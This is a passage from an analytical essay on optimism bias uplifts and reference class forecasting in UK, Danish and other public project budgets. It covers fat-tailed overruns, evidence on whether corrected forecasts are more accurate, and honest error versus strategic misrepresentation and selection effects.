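These figures would change a software appraisal considerably. Take the earlier system with a base estimate of £10 million and 24 months. HM Treasury's upper bounds raise it to £30 million and 37 months. The British means for the same stage, the outline business case, are 12% on cost and 83% on schedule, which give £11.2 million and 44 months. HM Treasury's table warns the approver mainly about money, whereas the newer data warn mainly about time. (The two schedules differ slightly in what they measure, because Oxford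 Global Projects counts from approval of the business case, not from contract award.)

De Reyck and colleagues questioned the cost figure for IT at the strategic outline case. The transport guidance recommended 200%, while the new mean was 69%, and they wrote that the older figure "may not be accurate anymore (or perhaps never was)". The 69% is uncertain too, since it seems to be the 42% from the full business case plus the standard step, but even a generous allowance for that leaves it far below 200%.

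HM Treasury has not acted on the difference. It appears never to have published the new values it promised for early 2021, so 200% remains the generic starting point for software.

### Fat tails

All the means from Oxford Global Projects are trimmed. The consultancy left out the best 5% and the worst 5% of projects before averaging, because a few extreme overruns would otherwise produce enormous uplifts. De Reyck and colleagues objected that extreme overruns are part of the risk, and that leaving them out means assuming they will not happen again. They would trim only figures that look like errors.

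Trimming alone probably does not explain the gap between 200% and the newer figures. To raise the international mean at the outline business case from 50% to 200%, the worst 5% of IT projects would have to overrun by an average of more than 3,000%. A few projects could overrun by that much, but it is very unlikely that one in twenty would.

Even the trimmed figures show how unevenly the overruns are spread. At the full business case, the middle 90% of international IT projects had a mean cost overrun of 42%. Half of all the projects had no overrun, and those between the median and the 80th percentile overran by 50% at most. The projects between the 80th and 95th percentiles must make up the rest:

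(90 × 42% − 30 × 50%) ÷ 15 = 152%

These projects therefore overran by at least 150% on average, and the worst 5%, which are not in the calculation, did worse still.

A distribution has a fat tail when very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The standard example is a power law, in which doubling the size of an overrun always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same number. Suppose 10% of projects overrun by more than 100%. Under a bell curve centred on zero, about one project in 200 would overrun by more than 200%, and one in seven million by more than 400%. Under a power law that divides the probability by 2.8 with each doubling, about one project in 28 would pass 200%, and one in 80 would pass 400%. A manager who assumed the bell curve would treat a 400% overrun as impossible, but under the power law a department with a few hundred IT projects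 should expect several.

Even a correct average is a poor guide to such a distribution. If 19 software projects in 20 finish exactly on budget and the other one overruns by 800%, the true mean overrun is 40%, but no project overruns by close to that amount. Someone who studies ten of these projects has a 60% chance of seeing no overruns and reporting a mean of zero. If the sample includes one overrun, the reported mean is 80%. Trimming the worst 5% of projects removes every overrun and brings the mean back to zero. The 80th percentile is also zero, so a cautious approver who budgets at P80 gets no warning of the risk.

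The right uplift therefore depends on how many projects the funder has. Flyvbjerg had suggested that an investor with many projects could use the median overrun, because savings on some would cover overruns on others. De Reyck and colleagues recommended the mean instead, and the example supports this. Its median overrun is zero, so a department using the median would budget £10 million for each of 100 such projects and could expect to overspend by £400 million in total. An uplift of 40% would cover the portfolio on average, provided that the department could move money between projects. With the same uplift, an organisation with only one project would set aside £4 million it didn't need in 19 cases out of 20, and would be £76 million short in the other.

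## Whether corrected forecasts have been more accurate

Since 2003, corrected budgets for large British transport projects have been about right on average, but many individual projects have still missed their budgets by a wide margin. Denmark's simpler version of the correction left about a third of the money for new roads unspent. The most direct test would compare each corrected estimate with the same project's actual outcome. In their 2021 peer review, De Reyck and colleagues were still asking the Department for Transport for a statistical comparison of this kind, 17 years after it published its first uplifts.

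### Before and after 2003

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) came closest to such a test. Park collected 39 British transport projects that were approved after 2003, finished before 2019 and cost more than $100 million each. The government keeps such records for only about six years and no longer had the files on earlier projects, so Park used Mott MacDonald's published averages for the period before the correction.

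| Type of procurement | Average overrun before (projects) | Average overrun after (projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 47% (39) | 4% (31) |
| Private finance | 1% (11) | 9% (8) |
| All | 38% (50) | 5% (39) |

Park concluded that the correction had worked, whether the original estimates were low because of honest optimism or because promoters wanted approval. The private finance figures moved in the opposite direction, but they cover only eight projects, which is too few to show much.

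The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the effect of the correction because the two figures measure different things. Mott MacDonald started from the strategic outline or outline business case, while Park started from the approval of construction, when the design was complete. Park acknowledged that much of the cost growth happens before then. Park's estimates also include contingency, and many of Mott MacDonald's probably did not. In addition, 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, while more than half of Mott MacDonald's conventional projects were buildings.

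A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Mott MacDonald's average overrun was 38% from the business case but only 21% from contract award, which is much closer to Park's starting point. The department's uplift for a road at P50 was 15%. If projects continued to overrun their base estimates by 21%, they would overrun the corrected estimates by:

1.21 ÷ 1.15 − 1 = 5%

This matches Park's result without assuming any improvement in how teams estimated or managed their projects. The later starting point reduces the overrun from 38% to 21%, and the uplift reduces it further to 5%. The exact match is partly luck, since the 21% comes from many kinds of project and Park does not give the uplift for each road. But it suggests that the correction accounts for about half of the fall in the overrun.

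That result is still useful, because an uplift is meant to add what the team left out, and it can do so even if the team is as optimistic as before. The British roads in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* fit this explanation. 202 of them cost an average of 20% more than their base estimates, so a 15% uplift would have covered most of the gap.

Park's sample leaves out cancelled projects, which could bias the result in either direction. If the worst projects were cancelled partway through, the 5% figure makes the corrected forecasts look more accurate than they were. But if approvers rejected bad projects at the start because the estimates were higher, the correction had a benefit that a study of finished projects cannot measure.

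### What an accurate average leaves out

Park's figures also separate bias from spread, and nearly all of the remaining error is spread.

| Budgets | Mean overrun | Median | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, set at P50 | 5% | −5% | 40% | −58% | 176% |
| UK, adjusted to P70 | −5% | −14% | 36% | −63% | 150% |
| US, set at P70 | 8% | 0% | 27% | −33% | 127% |

Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation. For the actual British budgets, that is 5.28² + 39.69², or 28 + 1,575, so bias accounts for less than 2% of the total. Adjusting the uplift further could remove that 2% but would leave the typical error almost unchanged.

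Judging by the extremes in Park's sample, a single project with a corrected budget of £100 million could have cost from £42 million to £276 million.

### The comparison with the United States

Construction methods and estimating software might have improved after 2003 anyway, so Park also looked at 68 American transport projects from the same years. Their sponsors estimated costs by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain cost and adds up the values. The resulting distribution of possible totals depends on the team's own judgement of how far each cost could vary.

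The British budgets were supposed to be enough for 50% of projects, and 62% stayed within them. The American budgets were supposed to be enough for 70%, but only 53% of projects stayed within them. The American result is clear evidence of overconfidence, because if the true rate had been 70%, the chance of a result this bad would have been only about 0.2%. The British result is consistent with the intended 50%, but with only 39 projects, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 75%.

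This comparison is more convincing than the one with Mott MacDonald, because both groups started from a similar point and built in the same period. It shows that the British budgets were better calibrated, since American sponsors were too confident in their estimates. But the American estimates were closer to the outturn, with a typical (root mean square) error of 28 percentage points, against 40 for the British budgets. The difference might come from the projects themselves, since Park did not match them one to one.

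Park also compared average overruns, after raising the British budgets by about 10% to put them at P70 as well. The difference was statistically significant for all projects together (p = 0.032) but not for roads alone (p = 0.085). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups performed the same, and researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

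These two p-values appear to come from different tests. Recalculating from the published means and standard deviations gives the 0.032 for all projects only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in Britain's favour, and the 0.085 for roads only with a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction. Both results are significant on a one-sided test, but neither is on a two-sided test, which gives 0.064 for all projects and 0.085 for roads. The result for roads is therefore only slightly weaker than the overall result, and both are borderline.

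### Two thousand railway jobs

A much larger British sample comes from Network Rail, which runs the country's railway infrastructure. *Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, examined 2,050 of its projects from 2009 onwards. Most were small repairs and improvements, with a median final cost of £509,000.

Network Rail's budget figure already contains a correction. Under its guidelines, Network Rail adds 60% to the base estimate at the first stage of a project and 40% at the second. From the third stage, it uses the average result of a quantified risk assessment, a Monte Carlo simulation based on the project's own risks.

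| Stage | Allowance in the budget figure | Average overrun beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defining the output | 60% | 3% |
| 2. Feasibility | 40% | 17% |
| 3. Choosing an option | Risk assessment | 18% |
| 4. Developing the option | Risk assessment | 9% |
| 5. Detailed design | Risk assessment | 4% |

The overall average was 7%, and the Department for Transport described the estimates as "reasonably accurate" in its covering note. De Reyck and colleagues thought the remaining overruns in the later stages occurred because teams set the ranges in their risk assessments too narrowly.

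The figures have limitations despite the large sample. Network Rail did not record the allowance separately, so De Reyck and colleagues assumed teams had followed the guidelines on average. They removed every project that overran by more than 500% or came in more than 50% under budget, because they suspected data errors or major scope changes. The study also missed a group of large improvement schemes that were still unfinished. The department said anyone appraising such a scheme should contact it and use better evidence where available.

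The average also combined two groups with different results. On average, projects that Network Rail carried out without a consortium finished on budget, while those with a consortium overran by 12%. A uniform uplift would be too high for the first group and too low for the second. Knowing which organisations were involved would improve the forecast more than adding a few thousand projects to the same average.

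### Tests on finished projects

Researchers can also test the method on finished projects. They calculate an uplift from some projects, apply it to the original estimates for others, and check whether the corrected figures are closer to the actual results than other forecasts were.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used real construction projects to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which updates a forecast from the cost and progress of the work so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. According to the summary in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, the sample was 56 projects, and the method did particularly well when the reference class contained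 only projects from the same company.

This supports the Treasury's rule that an organisation should use its own record first. But a narrow class contains few projects, and it is hard to know in advance what makes two projects similar. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, used interviews to identify six key properties for judging similarity. They then tested the method on 52 real projects by cross-validation, which keeps the projects used to calculate an uplift separate from those used to test it.

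Other retrospective tests have given mixed results. Bayram and Al-Jibouri built forecasts from three-quarters of a set of 420 Turkish buildings and tested them on the rest. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design existed, when the only estimate was a standard cost per unit of floor area. After the design was complete, simple regression and a type of neural network did better. In Saudi Arabia, a model based on the causes of past overruns beat both reference class forecasting and a fixed 10% contingency. A study of 65 projects at one chemical company concluded that reference class forecasting suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups, and is of limited use to a business with only a few types of project.

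Some of the evidence for the method does not test accuracy. Two studies of British offshore wind farms found that a larger budget and a longer schedule would make a new project more likely to stay within them. That is true of any forecast, however inaccurate. A project would hardly ever exceed a budget set ten times too high, even though the estimate would be very inaccurate.

The most promising results come from combining the two views. For eight car manufacturing plants, forecasts that started from the reference class and then adjusted for the details of each project were more accurate than forecasts based on either view alone. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the review, also recommends combining them. It has a commercial interest in reference class forecasting, so the review is more credible because it reports cases where other methods were more accurate.

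Retrospective tests can show whether past errors are useful for correcting forecasts, but not how people respond to a correction. The teams in these studies did not expect anyone to apply an uplift to their estimates, so they had no reason to offset one. Finding out whether past errors remain useful once estimators know about the correction requires testing it in real use.

### Denmark's standard uplifts

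Since 2007, Denmark has used a correction that leaves almost no room for judgement. The transport ministry (Transport- og Boligministeriet) set the same percentages for all its construction projects, 50% of the base estimate at the preliminary study and 30% when parliament decides. Of the 30%, the project receives 10 percentage points as a reserve and the ministry keeps the other 20 centrally. The project team cannot lower the percentage by showing that it has dealt with its risks.

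Overruns on Danish roads largely disappeared, but Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office, found that 32 road projects had cost 11.6 billion kroner (about 33%) less than the money allocated to them. Unused reserves accounted for 7.7 billion kroner of the difference.

The base estimates appear to have been too high before the correction. If every project received the full 30%, a road with a base estimate of 100 million kroner would have had an allocation of 130 million and cost about 87 million. Any uplift would have made that estimate less accurate. The Road Directorate had done little analysis of why costs were so low. Construction prices may have fallen after the 2008 financial crisis, or the earlier record of overruns may have made estimators more cautious.

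Draft figures in Svejvig's *PROGRAM DENMARK* (2025) show the same pattern. Eight roads under the old budgeting model overran by 4% on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. Ten roads under the new model came in 42% below budget on average, with a standard deviation of 12%. The spread fell and none of the ten overran, but the new bias was so large that the typical size of the error rose from about 20 percentage points to 44, which a count of overruns alone would not show.

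According to Rigsrevisionen, the auditors whom parliament appoints to review public accounts credited the model with solving the earlier problem of large overruns, but doubted that parliament had intended a third of the road money to remain unused until after the roads had opened. In 2019 the government lowered the percentages for roads on land to 40% and 15%. Bramsen, a later transport minister, explained that these projects had drawn less on their reserves than others. Even at the lower figure, the earlier roads would have left about 24% of the money unspent.

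A fixed uplift therefore needs regular checks against actual results. Denmark took 12 years to make a large change to its uplift. A road can take most of a decade from decision to final account, so an organisation may approve many more projects before it learns that its uplift is wrong.

The railway signalling programme had the opposite problem. In January 2009 parliament granted it 23.6 billion kroner based on a reference class forecast. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, reports that the railway's new management later announced that the programme would use its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. Themsen concludes that reference class forecasting does not make cost estimates more accurate, because people and organisations shape any estimate in ways no technique can remove.

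One project is not enough to support such a general conclusion, since an average uplift will not cover the worst outcomes. Themsen's case is more useful for showing how to judge success. The programme could have stayed within its corrected budget by delivering less, nine years late. A study of cost alone would then have counted the forecast as accurate.

More recent Danish data also show that correcting cost estimates does little to make schedules more accurate. *Public Civil Engineering Projects* (Koch and Frederiksen, 2025) covers 41 projects that the national auditor had analysed. Only 18% exceeded their budgets, and 47% came in more than 10% below them, but 60% were late. The fixed percentages apply to the cost estimate, so the schedules had no equivalent allowance.

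Software would be a harder test than roads. Denmark does not apply its fixed percentages to state IT projects, whose teams estimate their own allowance for risk. Svejvig's draft data include six large state IT projects that started after a new governance model took effect in 2011. Their mean cost overrun was 80%, the median was 26% and the largest was 402%. An 80% uplift would have left the median project 30% under budget and the worst 179% over. Six projects are too few to establish a pattern, but their overruns resemble the fat-tailed results in the much larger IT sample from Oxford Global Projects.

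### Hong Kong's reference classes

Hong Kong's government also studied the method, though its published work covers how to build a correction more than how well one performs. In 2012 its Development Bureau commissioned Flyvbjerg to assess whether the method was feasible for major roadworks, establish reference classes for them and compare the city's cost estimates with those elsewhere. The resulting paper, *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016), describes the method as a way to remove both optimism and deliberate understatement. Hon was a senior government official.

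The bureau's figures on public works suggest that an average uplift would suit Hong Kong badly. About 70 projects, or 10% of the total, needed extra money after approval, and they received HK$64.5 billion, about 7% of the funding for all projects. A 7% uplift on every project would have covered the total, but nine projects in ten would not have needed it, and the others would have needed far more. A central reserve would suit Hong Kong better.

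### Changes of scope

Peter Love and several colleagues reject the explanation behind the correction. They argue that costs grow mostly because clients change what they want and designers learn more about the work, and that comparing a finished project's cost with an early estimate makes ordinary development look like a forecasting failure. Flyvbjerg replied that the root cause is human bias, and that changes in scope and complexity do not adequately explain the growth in costs. He also argued that studies must use a consistent baseline and keep outliers, and accused his critics of breaking these rules.

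Love and his colleagues are right that the baseline matters, as the rough calculation from Park's data shows. But an uplift can still be useful even if their explanation is correct. If road projects regularly gain extra junctions after approval, an approver should expect the next one to gain some too, whether the cause is optimism or a council that changed its mind. The uplift fails only if scope changes are too irregular to predict from past projects.

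In their 2021 peer review, De Reyck and colleagues agreed that changes of scope often cause the largest overruns but did not accept them as an excuse. They recommended sending a project whose scope has grown significantly back to the strategic outline case for a new base estimate and approval. Suppose a £100 million road gains a £30 million junction. Under the present approach, the records may show a 30% overrun, which raises the uplift for every later road. With a new approval, the base estimate becomes £130 million and the records show no overrun. The approver can also refuse the junction. De Reyck and colleagues expected this to make uplifts smaller and more reliable.

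### High Speed 2

The first cost estimate for High Speed 2, the railway planned to link London with Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds, was £50 billion. According to a 2024 LSE blog post, the estimate rose to £80 billion and then to £106 billion by 2020, before the government cut back the project in 2023. The estimate therefore increased by 112%, although the successive figures may not use the same prices or cover the same work.

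High Speed 2 is a poor test of the percentage uplifts because it replaced them with a quantified risk assessment. The Department for Transport explained in its covering note that this assessment used the actual costs of other schemes and detailed lists of the project's own risks. According to the LSE post, the adjustments for optimism were consistently too low because officials believed they had already identified the relevant risks.

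This is the mitigation factor's weakness on a very large scale. A team can estimate the cost of a risk only if someone has thought of it, and a long list of risks may persuade people that it is complete. Network Rail used a similar approach in its later stages, where average overruns were between 4% and 18%, but most of its jobs were small and many were routine. The planners of a new high-speed railway had far less experience to draw on.

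The standard percentage might not have been enough either. If the £50 billion had been a base estimate, the Treasury's 66% uplift for non-standard civil engineering would have raised it to £83 billion, still £23 billion below the 2020 figure. But the higher estimate would have shown ministers most of the increase while they could still decide whether to go ahead.

### Budgets that fill

A larger estimate can also increase the project's cost. If everyone knows the money is available, contractors may bargain less hard and managers may approve improvements they would otherwise refuse. Park acknowledges this danger but does not test for it.

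In the Network Rail data, 52% of projects at the first stage finished below the corrected figure, 22% above it and 26% exactly on it. The exact matches are suspicious because costs that depended on weather, ground conditions and suppliers' prices would rarely match a forecast to the pound. De Reyck and colleagues suggested that teams may have spent money unnecessarily, or may have cut the scope when they reached the limit. Poor record-keeping could also explain some of the matches, since the study found many errors in the database.

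If teams do spend whatever they receive, a correction can make its own forecast accurate. Suppose a repair has a base estimate of £1 million and would cost £1.3 million under a tight budget. A 60% uplift gives the team £1.6 million, and the team spends all of it. The forecast matches the final cost, but the correction has wasted £300,000. In the next study of past projects, the repair appears as a 60% overrun against the base estimate, which supports keeping the uplift at 60%. Nobody can tell from final costs alone whether the uplift was right from the start or caused the extra spending.

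The Danish roads show that teams do not always spend the whole budget. The projects left 3.9 billion kroner unspent, in addition to their unused reserves. In its reply to the audit, Transportministeriet encouraged the Road Directorate to keep building each road as cheaply and quickly as possible, even if the result departed from the budget. The ministry also held two-thirds of the reserve, so a project could not simply spend that share. The signalling programme expected to use its whole reserve, but it was in serious trouble, so this does not show that the reserve caused the spending.

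De Reyck and colleagues recommended keeping the uplift out of the project's budget. The approver would use the corrected estimate to check whether the project was still worthwhile at the higher cost, and would hold the extra money for use across a whole portfolio of projects. The Treasury's example of Option Spruce works the same way.

This arrangement protects the money, but an inflated estimate can still affect which projects win approval. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected in 2017 that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects (TransportXtra, *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries*, 2017). Suppose two options each cost £100 million and provide benefits of £150 million, but one spends the money on construction and the other on staff. If only the construction option receives a 66% uplift, it appears to lose £16 million while the other gains £50 million.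 Preferring the staff option is sound if construction does overrun by 66% and staff costs do not overrun. If construction costs behave more like those of the Danish roads, appraisers will have rejected a good project, and they will not discover the mistake because a project that is never built has no final cost to compare with the estimate.

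## Honest error, deliberate understatement and selection

An overrun measured with the Treasury's formula can have at least three causes. The estimator may have believed a figure that was too low. The estimator may have known the figure was too low and submitted it to win approval. Or nobody may have been biased, and the approver chose a project whose estimate happened to be low. An uplift based on past overruns can correct the average in each case, but the cause affects whether estimators will cooperate and whether the approver will choose better projects.

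### Honest error

Some of the best evidence of honest error comes from people who had nothing to gain from a wrong forecast. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes new college students who expected, on average, to outperform 84% of the other students in their subject. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their predictions were 20% lower. They were still overconfident, but thinking about facts they already knew had removed part of the error. People in this position have no reason to resist an uplift, because they want the more accurate forecast it gives them.

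An honest estimate can also be too low on average because it gives the most likely cost instead of the average cost. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) found that early estimates for Swedish roads and railways were close to the most common outcome, which was well below the average. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of costing £100 million and a 30% chance of costing £200 million. Its most likely cost is £100 million and its average cost is £130 million. An estimate of £100 million is right about the most likely cost, but a department with many such projects will overspend by about 30%. The department could add a 30% uplift or ask its estimators for the average cost.

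Feedback should help honest estimators too, but it often doesn't. The Behavioural Insights Team found that people plan optimistically even when they know that most similar projects have overrun. They also tend to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. A team that blames its last delay on one unreliable supplier will see no reason to change its next estimate. It would probably learn more from a list of all its past estimates and outcomes, because ten overruns in a row are harder to blame on bad luck.

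### Strategic misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval or funding. Flyvbjerg's main example is a city that competes with others for national money to build a railway. If the other cities submit low estimates, an honest city will lose, so no city has a reason to correct its figures unless the others do too. Project managers have confirmed that such misrepresentation is common. Flyvbjerg expects honest optimism to explain most errors where political and organisational pressure is low, and misrepresentation to explain most where it is high, although one project can suffer from both.

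Flyvbjerg also argued that if poor data and models were the main problem, high and low estimates would roughly cancel out, and forecasts would improve as methods did. Instead, costs exceeded estimates by an average of 44.7% for railways and 20.4% for roads, and accuracy did not improve in 70 years of data.

Park describes a disagreement between Flyvbjerg and Kahneman about whether reference class forecasting can correct deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that its potential is low when the understatement is deliberate, because "the demand for accuracy is simply not there". Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce every kind of bias, including deliberate bias, as long as independent agencies carry out the check. The correction is based on the outcomes of past projects, so it does not depend on the current team's motives.

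Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagree less than they seem to. Flyvbjerg agrees, in the same paper, that the method bypasses strategic bias, but doubts that promoters who benefit from a low figure will want to use it. He would make promoters carry the full risk of their forecasts, have auditors or other independent analysts review the forecasts, and consider professional or even criminal penalties for people who consistently mislead. Kahneman also makes independent review a condition, so they differ mainly over how much else is necessary. Some of the disagreement is about words, because Kahneman used "optimism bias" for both honest and deliberate optimism, while Flyvbjerg uses it only for the honest kind.

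The first recorded use of the Department for Transport's uplifts shows that an independent check can work without establishing motive. In 2004 a company owned by Edinburgh's council estimated the base cost of a second tram line at £255 million and added 25%, for a total of about £320 million. The consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a committee of the Scottish Parliament and applied the department's 40% and 57% uplifts for railways, which gave £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. Arup thought the company had prepared its estimate rigorously, but still concluded that the total was too low. However, the department had published the uplifts only that summer, so the company had had little time to adapt its base estimate to them, which later promoters could do more easily.

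Park sees the smaller British overruns after 2003 as support for Kahneman. They are weak support, because Park had no evidence about which promoters had deliberately understated their costs.

### Selection

Suppose an approver must choose between three options that would each really cost £100 million. Each estimate is equally likely to be £80 million, £100 million or £120 million, independently of the other two. The estimates are right on average, and nobody is optimistic or dishonest. The approver picks the option with the lowest estimate.

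There are 27 equally likely combinations of estimates. The lowest figure is £80 million in 19 of them, £100 million in seven, and £120 million in one. The average estimate for the chosen option is therefore:

(19 × £80m + 7 × £100m + 1 × £120m) ÷ 27 = £86.7m

The project still costs £100 million, so it overruns by an average of £13.3 million. If the approver made many such choices, the Treasury's formula would show an average bias of about 17%. The estimates for the two rejected options are too high by an average of £6.7 million, but nobody finds out because those options are never built. With ten options instead of three, the lowest estimate would average just over £80 million, and the average overrun would be almost £20 million.

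The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are equally good and the estimating errors follow a bell curve. The chosen option then falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to their work, puts the shortfall at around two standard deviations for 30 options.

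The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one can rank first without a lucky estimate. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations when each of three options is better than the next by one standard deviation, and at 0.21 when the gap is two. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the curse persists more than they first thought.

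Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied this reasoning to Flyvbjerg's argument. Their model assumes that forecasts of project payoffs are right on average across all candidates. They prove that forecasts for the approved projects still exceed actual payoffs on average, provided that a higher forecast makes approval more likely. This holds even if forecasts only partly influence the decision.

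To see how large the effect could be, they took the 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan and treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced an average cost overrun of about 15%, and a standard deviation of 50% produced an average overrun of about 30%. In a larger pool, with a standard deviation of 40% and only one project in ten selected, the average overrun was almost 40%.

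Errors of this size are realistic. Eliasson later compared the final costs of 276 Swedish projects with the last national plan before the decision to build, and found a standard deviation of 36%. But for selection alone to produce Flyvbjerg's 44.7% for railways, it would have to be very strict, or the estimates even less certain. Selection also has less effect if politicians choose projects for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, as some studies cited by Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest they do.

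The simulation shows that selection could cause overruns of the usual size, but not that it did. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and describe their paper as refuting Flyvbjerg's argument without refuting his conclusion. An average overrun above zero cannot prove that anyone lied, or even that the original estimates were biased.

### One uplift for every option

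If selection caused the overrun, a uniform uplift will improve the budget but not the choice between options. A 15% uplift turns estimates of £80 million, £100 million and £120 million into £92 million, £115 million and £138 million, and the first option is still the cheapest. Eliasson makes the same criticism of using one uplift for all projects of a type. The order also stays the same if the approver ranks options by benefit-cost ratio, because the uplift divides every ratio by 1.15. The order can change if the approver ranks by benefits minus costs, because the uplift adds more pounds to an expensive option than to a cheap one.

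A uniform uplift can change the decision whether to build at all. Suppose a project is estimated at £80 million, or £92 million after the uplift, but would really cost £100 million. If the benefits are worth £90 million, the uplift leads the approver to reject the project and avoid a loss of £10 million. If they are worth £95 million, the approver will still go ahead and lose £5 million. The uplift is too small here because it corrects the average chosen estimate, and £80 million is below that average.

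Raising the approval threshold also strengthens the selection effect. A project then needs a lower base estimate to be approved, so more of the approved projects will have estimates that are too low by chance. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that the average error among approved projects rises with the threshold. An uplift calculated from projects approved under the old threshold could therefore be too small under the new one.

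Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior expectation, such as the average cost of similar projects, and to move the most uncertain estimates furthest. If both the true costs and the estimating errors follow bell curves, the calculation is:

corrected estimate = class average + w × (estimate − class average)

w = variance of true costs ÷ (variance of true costs + variance of estimating errors)

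Suppose similar projects cost £100 million on average, with a standard deviation of £10 million. One option uses a familiar design and is estimated at £95 million. Errors in estimates for such designs have a standard deviation of £5 million. Another option uses an untried method and is estimated at £85 million, with a standard deviation of £25 million for the error. The correction gives the two estimates weights of 0.8 and 0.14, with the remaining weight on the £100 million average, so the corrected estimates are £96 million and £98 million. The familiar design is now the cheaper choice, although its original estimate was £10 million higher.

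Flyvbjerg similarly describes reference class forecasting as moving the forecaster's best guess towards the average of the class. The published uplifts instead multiply every estimate in a class by the same number. To use Smith and Winkler's method, an approver would also need to know how uncertain each estimate was.

### Changes of scope

All three explanations assume that the finished project is the one the estimator priced, but it often isn't. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, by Andalib and Mills, describes a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns. Costs rose by an average of about 350% before construction and about 45% during it. In one case, a plan to upgrade an old ski jump grew into two new jumps and a large arena, so even a perfect estimate for the upgrade would not have matched the final cost.

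Flyvbjerg's 2004 transport guidance treats such changes as normal events that an experienced planner should expect. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) measures overruns from the decision to build, to check whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. It accepts the contract price as the right baseline for judging a contractor, so critics such as Love, who prefer that baseline, are partly answering a different question.

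Changes of scope need not bias cost estimates. *Make or Break*, which treats changes and rework as inevitable in construction, points out that changes can also reduce a contract's value. If they raised and lowered costs equally often, they would widen the spread of costs without changing the average. In Sweden, however, estimates rose for about 70% of projects between entering the national plan and being ready to build. The average increase was almost 60%, although estimates for half of the projects rose by 20% or less. Costs rose by only another 7% from the decision to build to the final account.

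Eliasson attributes the growth in cost to the difficulty of cancelling a project once it is in the plan. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is necessary can then demand expensive additions, and managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design. An uplift can predict this growth but does not prevent it.

A change of scope can also hide a deliberate understatement. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the cost of redesigning the surrounding roads. The roads later became a separate project, which cost more than the opera house. No one can tell from the final accounts alone whether someone left the roads out to win approval or sincerely regarded them as a different project.

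Recording the cost of each change to a project would settle part of the argument. If a project estimated at £100 million finishes at £180 million and £60 million of that paid for approved additions, the original design cost £120 million, 20% more than estimated. The additions account for the other 60 percentage points of the overrun. Swedish planning documents usually list what a project has gained or lost but rarely give the cost, so this calculation is seldom possible.

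### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave different evidence.

| Evidence | Honest error | Deliberate understatement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost estimate | Same as the published one | Higher than the published one | Same as the published one |
| Estimates for rejected projects | Too low | Too low | Too high on average |
| Same team after feedback | Should improve | Stays too low while low figures win | Overruns continue while approvers choose between uncertain estimates |

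The most direct test of whether an underestimate was deliberate is to compare private and published estimates. Members of Kahneman's textbook-writing team wrote down their forecasts privately and were still far too optimistic, which suggests honest error. Public bodies could ask estimators for a sealed forecast that the approver would not see until the project was finished. This would work only if estimators trusted that the forecast would stay sealed until then, because a private figure much higher than the published one would be embarrassing evidence of deliberate understatement.

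Rejected projects are harder to study, and Eliasson and Fosgerau relied on simulation because they had no data on them. A funder could pay independent estimators to examine a sample of rejected proposals, or follow projects that it first refused and later approved. Comparing funding rounds that had many applicants with rounds that had few would be easier but less useful, because stronger competition increases the selection effect and also gives promoters more reason to understate their costs.

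Eliasson and Fosgerau also propose a test that needs only finished projects. If selection contributes to the optimism and forecast errors are independent of a project's quality, the projects with the worst actual payoffs should have the most overoptimistic forecasts, because a poor project is chosen only if its estimate happens to be too favourable. A deliberately inflated estimate could also get a poor project chosen, so a positive result would not rule out deception.

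Repeated errors by one team are also ambiguous. An honest team may never learn what its projects finally cost, and a team with unbiased estimates will keep going over budget if approvers choose only its cheapest-looking proposals. It would be more informative to compare the same team's forecasts when approval depends on them and when it does not. If a team's estimates are too low in funding applications but accurate in its own staffing plans, honest optimism is unlikely to explain the difference.

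Sweden offers a rough version of this comparison. Its Transport Administration has little reason to understate the cost of a particular project, because its budget depends on the total grant for national infrastructure. Cost estimates still rose by almost 60% during planning. This suggests that estimates can rise sharply even when the estimator is honest, although Eliasson, who makes this argument, works for the administration. Outsiders may also have influenced the figures, since local promoters want their projects to look cheap and the government sometimes orders the administration to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

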